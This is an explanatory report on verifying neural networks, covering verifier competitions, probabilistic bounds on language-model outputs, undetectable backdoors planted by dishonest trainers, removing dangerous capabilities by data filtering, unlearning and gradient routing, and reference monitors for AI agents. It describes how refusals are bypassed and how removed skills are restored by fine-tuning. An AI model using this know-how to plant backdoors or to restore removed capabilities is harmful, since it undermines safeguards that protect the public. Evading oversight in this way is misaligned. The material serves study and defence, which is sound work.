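Suppose that each input lies between 0 and 2, and that the output must never exceed 3. The simplest method works out the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4.

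This bound is sound. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) defines soundness to mean that the calculated set contains every value that can occur. But 4 is more than 3, so the calculation doesn't prove the property, and it doesn't produce a counterexample either. The bound is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could reach 2 at once, when h₁ reaches 2 only if x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and then h₂ is 0.

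Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack in the bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ lies between 0 and 2, so y is at most 2. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 2, so y is again at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound, closes the case if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the case in two and tries again on each half. It can split on the sign of a neuron's input, as here, or cut the range of a network input in half. A neuron whose input can't change sign within X needs no split. If the inputs of *n* neurons can change sign, there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

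Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −2 and 2, the function max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 2)/2.

Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 2 without any split. The lines work better than intervals here because they preserve how each neuron depends on the inputs. In larger networks the linear bounds are also loose, so the best current verifiers combine them with branch and bound.

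### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Apart from its ReLUs, a network of this kind is a set of linear equations, which the simplex algorithm handles well. Each ReLU adds two possible cases, since either the neuron's input is negative and its output is 0, or its output equals its input. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that trying both cases for every neuron makes the search grow exponentially. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate this rule, repairs the violations, and splits a neuron into two cases only as a last resort. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many neurons never need a split.

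*Reluplex* also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network. Let 0 and 1 stand for false and true. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. If a network adds up one such neuron per clause, the total is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true, and a few more neurons can rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Deciding whether this network ever outputs 0 therefore also decides whether some choice of values makes the formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

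So unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm answers every such question in time polynomial in the network's size. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be quick to verify. The question is also decidable, unlike many questions about ordinary programs, because branch and bound would always finish given enough time. Designers can also choose networks that are easy to verify.

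One test in the field's annual competition consists of 100 random formulas, each with up to 100 variables, turned into networks in this way. Four tools solved all of them in 2026, although random formulas are not necessarily the hardest.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs describe the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each of its five outputs is a score for one possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

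Experts could write down what such a network must do. For example, when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict", the advice to do nothing, must not have the lowest score. The condition and the requirement are both simple inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can use them directly.

In the original work, ten such properties took between seconds and days to check, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now settle all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. The verifiers did well, but the prototype networks failed about a quarter of the checks. Four tools each found violations of all 50 properties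 in a newer set on monotonicity. A monotonic architecture would have met such properties whatever its weights.

Even a complete set of proofs would cover only the network's outputs for given sensor readings. Whether following the network's advice prevents a collision also depends on the aircraft's sensors and how the aircraft moves. Some verifiers, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can analyse a network together with a model of the vehicle it controls.

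### The 2026 competition

The competition has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one.

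The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no incorrect results. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
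| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

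The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools settled all of them. The vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, are about a thousand times smaller, but the winner settled only 62% of their instances. The products inside attention make tight bounds hard to calculate and also rule out a general Lipschitz bound. For the traffic sign classifiers, which use weights of +1 or −1, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

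VGG16 is by far the largest network, but each question about it is only whether tiny changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, can alter the classification. The questions about the vision transformers are similar, with every colour value allowed to move by one step out of 255. These transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly.

These percentages depend on how people chose the instances. The transformer benchmark excludes cases that an older method could prove easily and sets a limit of 100 seconds, so the results understate what the tools could do on typical cases with more time. It also excludes nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" could look perfect. One tool, ACT, reported 200 proofs out of 200 but gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

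Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner's error came in a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from ordinary searches. Such errors matter because any guarantee about a network depends on the verifier being correct. The organisers' long-term aim is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

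### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network may add numbers in different orders and so give slightly different outputs.

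The difference matters when an output lies almost exactly on the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property may hold as written but fail once the conditions are relaxed in this way. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input had to meet the written conditions exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input using a fixed version of one program. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still got its points, but its answer could not count against a tool that had found a proof. The organisers call this a compromise, since no definition of a valid counterexample in such borderline cases is independent of the software.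 Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding error in their bounds when they run on an ordinary processor. If a tool doesn't do this, its proof about the mathematical network doesn't strictly cover the program on the aircraft, and an engineer should leave a margin around the limit.

### Training for a better bound

Developers can make verification easier by training for it. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example x. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over a whole region around x:

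bound(x) ≥ the largest loss at any x′ in the region.

The region might contain every image that differs from x by at most 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. The computer calculates the bound on the network's output by passing intervals through the network, as in the two-neuron example. Because the calculation consists of simple steps, the computer can also calculate how each weight affects the bound, as gradient descent requires.

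After this kind of training, a verifier still has to check the finished network, one image at a time, to give any guarantee. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with a recent version of the method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. This table shows four of the results. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs.

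| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so training on the bound lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for the small region and nearly 40 for the larger one. Gradient descent can lower the bound by making the network more robust, but it can also do so by making the network simpler, which tightens the intervals. This excludes some of the most accurate networks. The networks with Lipschitz bounds described earlier have a similar loss of accuracy.

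The wide network is more accurate than the normal one but has fewer certified answers. It may still be at least as robust, because the verifier left 14.3% of its images undecided. The share of its answers that are correct and stable is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the normal network. These ranges overlap, so the experiment can't show which is better. Improvements in training are of limited use if the proofs can't be completed.

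### Verifiers for language models

A language model gives a probability distribution over answers, so the question becomes how likely its answer to one prompt is to pass a given test. An oracle supplies the test, as in the work of Nazeri and colleagues.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on this probability. Suppose a model answers "Sorry" and stops there with probability 0.7, starts with "Sure" with probability 0.2, and starts with something else with probability 0.1. "Sorry" passes the test, so the probability of passing is at least 0.7. BEAVER then extends the most likely unfinished answer, "Sure". If half of its continuations end in a forbidden answer, those answers have probability 0.1, so the probability of passing is at most 0.9. The remaining 0.2 is unresolved. Each step narrows the gap, and both bounds are valid whenever the search stops.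 The paper proves that extending the most likely unfinished answer first narrows the gap fastest.

The BEAVER paper reports results for five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tests. In the first, the answer must not contain any of 3,294 leaked email addresses. In the second, it must not match any of a list of patterns for insecure code. In the third, it must not get a high toxicity score from a trained classifier. Each test used 300 prompts, each combining a request with a hostile system prompt. A prompt was called risky if the probability of passing was provably below 0.9, and safe if it was provably at least 0.9. For toxicity, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts and 142 safe ones, while Gemma-3-12B had 281 risky and 1 safe. Each prompt took about two minutes. Sampling answers at random with the same budget certified far fewer prompts.

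A prompt that is safe by this definition can still produce a toxic answer one time in ten. The tests also covered only short answers, of at most 16 tokens in the email test and 32 in the others. If a model had two equally likely next tokens at every step, it could give more than 4 billion different 32-token answers, each with a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. BEAVER ignored anything below 1 in 1,000 in the 32-token tests, so it would leave all of these answers unresolved. The bounds also assume plain sampling, without the adjustments that many products make.

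BEAVER can also check the final answer that follows a model's written reasoning. A small experiment with two reasoning models covered cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test. The final answer was still provably risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, so reading only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

Nazeri and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the probability of harm, but for answers of up to 128 tokens. They asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of an explosive and used a list of three chemical names to decide whether an answer was harmful. Random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer, which implies with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 5%. Using a search that picks which partial answers to extend based on the model's internal activations, they proved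 that the probability is at least 4 in 10 million. These two bounds are about five orders of magnitude apart.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, check language model outputs with a standard tool for analyzing random processes. At each step, their program follows only the most likely tokens, for example those that make up 90% of the probability, and groups the others together. The result is exact for this reduced process. But if each step drops 10% of the probability, only about 35% remains covered after ten tokens, and rare harmful answers are likely to be in the rest.

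In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try a more general approach, replacing the transformer with a simpler machine that existing methods can analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, and each token it reads moves it between them with certain weights. The authors describe how to construct an automaton that imitates a transformer with one attention layer, and bound the error for all texts up to a chosen length. One step has a gap, because their construction needs information about the last token before it has read the text. This doesn't affect the automaton, which they build directly from the transformer's outputs. The main obstacle is size, because the method fills a table with about 10²⁰ entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length limit of two. They have not run it on any real model.

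| Work | What it proves | For which prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Lower and upper bounds on the probability that an answer of up to 16 or 32 tokens passes a test | One at a time | Five, with 4 to 70 billion parameters |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer of up to 128 tokens | One at a time | Three, with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
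| Gross and colleagues | Exact probabilities for a cut-down version of text generation | One starting text at a time | Versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and others |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A bound on the error of an automaton that imitates the model | All texts up to a chosen length | None, and the theory covers one layer |

The methods that run on real models work on one prompt at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues extend theirs to a collection of prompts by sampling from it. For each of the five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their email collection were risky. This statistical bound applies only to that collection, and an attacker can write a prompt from outside it. Agarwal and colleagues note that a verifier that only observes outputs must, in the worst case, try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

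### Scale and specification

Faster verifiers would not make every property provable. The requirement that a model never output any of 3,294 addresses, whatever the prompt, is exact, and only the scale of the model and its possible inputs prevents a proof. "Never deceives" has no formal specification, so a verifier could not check it even with unlimited time. Harmfulness also lacks one, which is why Wadhwa and colleagues rely on an oracle.

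Small networks can lack a specification to verify too. No formula defines the set of all images that show a stop sign, so a verifier can't check whether a network recognises every one. Researchers instead check whether small changes to an image with a known label alter the network's answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observes that most work in the field has been on this kind of robustness. The benchmarks with a real requirement from outside the network mostly come from engineering. Examples of these requirements are limits on the flow in a power line or the error of a database index.

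The competition's sentence classifiers show how a substitute can fall short. One of them must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers reworded each question in many ways, used a separate language model to turn the versions into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them. The verifier proves or refutes that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Of all 1,080 boxes, 418 passed. But a new rewording may fall outside its box, and the proof covers neither that case nor the separate model. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee the property that engineers want, unlike meeting the stricter substitute that eliminated SQL injection.

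Proofs about a program that a model has written avoid both obstacles to some extent, because they concern the program and not the network.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

If a company pays someone else to train its network, that trainer may be dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the trainer can plant a backdoor, a secret way of slightly changing almost any input so that the network gives the output the trainer wants.

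A trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier by adding a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. The signature can be hidden, for instance, in the faintest detail of an image, and only the holder of a secret key can produce one. A tester who can only try inputs has practically no chance of finding an input on which the tampered network differs from the original network. The proof of this assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. Someone who can read the weights may notice the added part.

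Another construction holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the usual procedure on unaltered data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is hard to solve. It covers networks with a random first layer that stays fixed while the rest is trained, but does not extend to deep networks in which gradient descent trains every layer.

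The theorem is consistent with the certificates above. Almost every input to a tampered network has another input nearby that gets a different answer, so a sound verifier will never certify the network as robust to changes of that size. An efficient sound verifier can't certify the honest networks from the same procedure either, because it could then be used to detect the backdoor. A company that doesn't trust its supplier therefore has a reason to insist on a network that it can certify, such as one with a Lipschitz bound, even if that network is less accurate. No such certificate exists for large language models. The theorem doesn't show that anyone has planted a backdoor in one of them, or that ordinary training produces anything similar by accident, but good test results would not rule out a backdoor of the signature type.

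## Removing a capability so that it cannot be misused

Developers who worry about misuse want a network to lack an ability that it would otherwise have. Training a model to refuse questions about biological weapons leaves the knowledge in its weights, so an attacker needs only a prompt that gets past the refusal. No prompt could extract the knowledge from a model that had never acquired it.

Removing a capability from a network resembles deleting a dangerous function from a program. If a program contains no code that erases files, no input can make it run such code. Taking a tool away from an agent has a similar effect, although the network keeps its knowledge. Deletion has limits even in ordinary software, where attackers have chained together fragments of a program's existing code to produce new behavior. Removal is harder in a network because it has no list of functions, and the weights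 behind a dangerous skill may also support harmless ones.

### What would count as proof of absence

Suppose a company keeps its model on its own servers. Absence would then mean that, for every prompt, the model does the dangerous task no better than a model that never learned it. When anyone can download the weights, the claim must also cover people who change them, usually by fine-tuning the model on texts about the missing subject. Nobody can promise total absence in that case, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a new model from scratch. A realistic claim concerns the price:

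cost(θ) ≥ c

Here cost(θ) is the least data, computing and expertise that anyone needs to bring the skill up to a dangerous level, starting from the weights θ.

Testers can try only some attacks. If one restores the skill, cost(θ) is at most what that attack used. If all of them fail, an untried attack that uses less may still work. Experiments therefore give upper bounds on cost(θ), but a guarantee needs a lower bound.

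### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to remove documents about the subject before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from scientific papers on the subject, and a program then set aside every training document that contained at least two of them. A stricter version of the filter deleted all of these documents, while a more selective version passed some of them to a small trained classifier, which decided which ones to keep.

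The strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but relevant to biological weapons. The unfiltered model answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

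Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. Filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this version, and they lost little on tests of unrelated knowledge.

More importantly, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens from the removed subject. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good data would be the bottleneck, since WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the work, says in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*,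 that it aims to resist attackers who are short of data and does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

Filtering gives an exact guarantee that a deleted document has no influence on the weights, because training never used it. This holds whatever the network learns, while differentially private training offers only a weaker version of the guarantee for documents that stay in the data. But a skill rarely depends on one document, so removing the skill requires the filter to recognise all the relevant ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant.

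Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored each document with a small language model trained to spot harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing achieves 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on harmless tests, and left resistance to further training for future work.

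Chen and colleagues also tried adding a much more capable model as a second judge. This model had done best on sample documents that the researchers generated for testing, but the combined filter slightly raised the harmful score. They suspect that real training documents differ from the samples, or that a written description of harm misses distinctions that a classifier can learn from examples. A filter's score on the test set was a poor guide to its effect on the trained model.

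### Unlearning after training

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to make an existing model forget. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

‖h(x) − u‖² + α · ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²

Here x is a text on the forbidden subject, x′ is any other text, h is the model's activations, h₀ is the original model's activations, and u is a random vector. The first term scrambles the model's processing of the forbidden subject, and the second preserves its processing of other texts.

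Both terms are soft penalties on sampled texts, so gradient descent can satisfy them with a small change that diverts the activations and leaves most of the weights that encode the knowledge as they were. Experiments on a related method, circuit breaking, fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that its effect disappeared quickly even when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas the filtered models learned nothing about the forbidden subject from the same text.

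Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a more favourable case by training a model to imitate the outputs of a reference model that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on tests but differ greatly in how fast they relearn a subject, so low test scores are weak evidence that an ability is absent.

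Lee and colleagues' remedy is distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first one's outputs. If the second network starts from random weights and the first no longer shows the unwanted ability, the second is unlikely to acquire it. Training a large network from random weights takes a great deal of computing, so they also propose a version that needs less. It partly overwrites a copy of the unlearned model with random noise, then trains the copy to recover the original's outputs. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but leaves more to relearn. This method made unlearning harder, though not impossible, to reverse, including on the WMDP questions.

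### Confining a skill to weights that developers delete

Gradient routing aims to make a network store a skill in known weights. Suppose a network outputs (r + f) · x, and developers will later delete f. General training, with f switched off, has set r to 3, and a training text on the forbidden subject has input 1 and target output 5. Ordinary gradient descent raises r and f equally, to 4 and 1. Setting f to 0 afterwards leaves an output of 4, so half of the change learned from the text remains. Gradient routing instead discards the gradient for r on forbidden texts, so r stays at 3 and f rises to 2. Deleting f then returns the output to 3.

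*Gradient Routing* (2024) applied this to a language model with 0.7 billion parameters by sending the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers and later deleting those neurons. Even after a little retraining on virology, the loss was 0.182 higher than before on virology texts and only 0.032 higher on general text, so routing 20 tokens had affected the whole subject.

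Shilov and colleagues refined the method and trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Articles classified as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. In every layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for these articles, then set the reserved weights to zero at the end of training. The resulting network did worse on biology than networks that were trained on filtered data and were equally good at general text. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after RMU, and about as much as after strict filtering. The method slowed general learning by about 5%.

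Deleting the reserved weights removes them exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that the forbidden knowledge was stored only there. Forbidden texts never directly change the other weights. For most general articles, however, Shilov and colleagues kept the reserved weights switched on, so those weights could influence how the others learned. Switching them off for all general articles would make the result almost equivalent to filtering. It would also lose the method's main advantage, that unlabelled texts on the forbidden subject tend to update the reserved weights anyway.

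They measured that advantage by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the final model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7%. An ordinary filter lets through all the Spanish it fails to recognise.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. Their main model had 800 million parameters and four such subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, each with about 0.25% as much text as the 16 billion tokens of general data. One training run produced a model that could match five separately filtered ones. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and it remained effective after further training on malicious data,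 whereas a model treated with an unlearning method recovered the capability almost completely. A company could use this to keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it will.

### Whether removal improves with scale

The relative effect of removal grows with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes deleting individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, it reports a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine, meaning the model knew roughly as much medicine as an ordinary one trained with a 7,000th of the computing. The slowdown was smaller for smaller models. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered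 and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Roland and colleagues compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Suppose a small filtered model is as good at the removed skills as its unfiltered counterpart was after 10% of its training, and a filtered model trained with ten times the compute matches its own counterpart after 5%. The larger model has lost more relative to its counterpart, but its remaining skill corresponds to about five times as much unfiltered training compute as the small model's. They confirm that their larger models remain better at the removed skills in absolute terms, and what an attacker can do depends on the absolute level.

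### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model became steadily better at attacking software during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both for the public version.

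Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which the model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The table gives the scores from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security material removed | 81% |
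| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training raised K3's score by 57 points, and removing the security material lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that solves four in five of these tasks still has the skill.

The remaining 81% may come from security material that the filter missed, or general programming may teach most of what an attacker needs. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Finding a flaw in the Linux kernel requires reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it does to memory, and continuing to try when an attempt fails. Ordinary programming uses all of these skills, and Moonshot deliberately kept its general coding tasks. The company also removed material only from the later stages of training, so K3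 kept anything it had already learned.

Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It reported that DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released version, so the removal achieved that aim.

### What the model can work out or read

Hacking depends less on rare documents than knowledge of biological facts does, because a way to exploit a program can be worked out from the program's code, which the attacker can supply. A model can't guess the result of a particular virus experiment from general biology, or at least not easily.

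An attacker can also easily supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and asked them with and without the paper's summary in the prompt. Filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary but came close to the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied text, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied text. The model helps an attacker less if they must first find the right paper, since they could also read it themselves. This limitation matters less as models become better at finding and combining papers themselves.

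Better reasoning would weaken removal even if nobody supplied the missing facts. If a perfect filter left no trace of a dangerous recipe in the weights, a sufficiently capable model might still work it out from more general knowledge, as the person who first discovered it did. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a LessWrong post, asks whether removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues would still help once models can re-derive what they lack. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

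### Whether any method gives a bound

Each method makes something certain, but none of these certainties concerns the skill.

| Method | What is certain | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deleted documents had no influence on the weights | Low scores on factual tests, and restoration that took far more training than after unlearning |
| Unlearning | Nothing beyond the outputs tested | Low scores, which a little further training reversed |
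| Unlearning, then distillation into a network with random weights | The new network learned only from the old one's outputs | Restoration took more training than after unlearning alone |
| Gradient routing | The reserved weights are gone | Restoration took about as much training as after filtering |

Nobody has proved a lower bound on cost(θ) for any of them. A proof would have to show that no training method, including methods not yet invented, could restore the skill at a cost below the bound. Against the attacks that researchers tried, filtering and routing raised the measured cost by a factor of seven in one study and by more than ten in another, compared with unlearning. This is useful evidence when the likely attacker has little data, but it doesn't show that the skill is absent, which matters especially for a model whose weights can't be recalled.

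### Systems without goals

Filtering training data seems to remove facts more reliably than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models trained without toxic text that were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as going along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, deleting documents about deception would not produce a model that can't deceive.

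In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. They propose a system called Scientist AI that would be intelligent but have few affordances and, by design, no goals. It would build theories that explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities.

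The claimed guarantee rests on the training objective, which rewards only accurate probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the system answers q. Under the usual loss for predictions, its average loss is

−0.7 · ln(q) − 0.3 · ln(1 − q).

When the true probability is 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and its only minimum is at q = 0.7. A system at the minimum on every question could not bias its answers towards a goal. Bengio and colleagues expect training to approach that minimum as computing power grows.

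As with an exact penalty, the guarantee holds only at the minimum of the loss. A network that gave slanted answers to one question in a million would have almost the same average loss as one that gave none. The correct probabilities also depend on which theories the system includes and the prior probability it assigns to each.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a published forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm, so that the chance really is 5%, while a forecast of 90% starts a panic and makes 90% correct. Both forecasts are accurate, so choosing which one to publish also sets the chance of a run. The designers could ask for the probability that would hold if nobody read the forecast, but then the system would need a reliable model of conditions it never observes.

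Bengio and colleagues accept that agency could arise in unexpected ways. It could arise even if the network has no flaw. A short program can repeatedly query the system for how likely each available action is to achieve some goal, then carry out the action most likely to succeed. The combination is an agent, although the network itself still pursues no goal. The design also doesn't remove dangerous knowledge, since a good predictor of biology could estimate which changes would make a virus spread faster. The system's owner would still have to control who may query it and what other programs do with the answers.

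## Keeping the network outside the trusted part of the system

Developers who can't show that a network lacks a harmful ability or habit can still limit what its outputs can do. Similarly, a bank doesn't need proof that every cashier is honest if its vault opens only when two managers turn their keys. The parts of a system that its security depends on are called its trusted computing base. For the vault, these are the lock and the managers, but not the cashiers. For a system that contains a language model, the design question is how to build this base from a small amount of ordinary code and keep the model's billions of unexplained weights out of it.

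Engineers have a name for the code that does the checking. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks every access to a protected resource against a policy. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, use Anderson's three demands to compare defences for AI agents:

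- The system must invoke the monitor every time, so that no action can go around it.
- The monitor must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it polices can't change it.
- It must be small enough for people to verify.

A large model can't meet the third requirement, so a second model that judges the first one's actions can't serve as a reference monitor, but a short program can. A language model acts on the world by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software then carries out or refuses the request, so it is a natural place for the check.

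Short programs also contain mistakes. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, a paper from the company Mashin, McCann (2026) specified the permission rules of the company's agent software in a proof assistant, then compared the running system with the specification on random inputs. The 188th input exposed a permission bug that the ordinary unit tests had missed. More than 70,000 random sequences then produced no disagreement, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the running code matches the specification.

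### An assistant that reads a stranger's email

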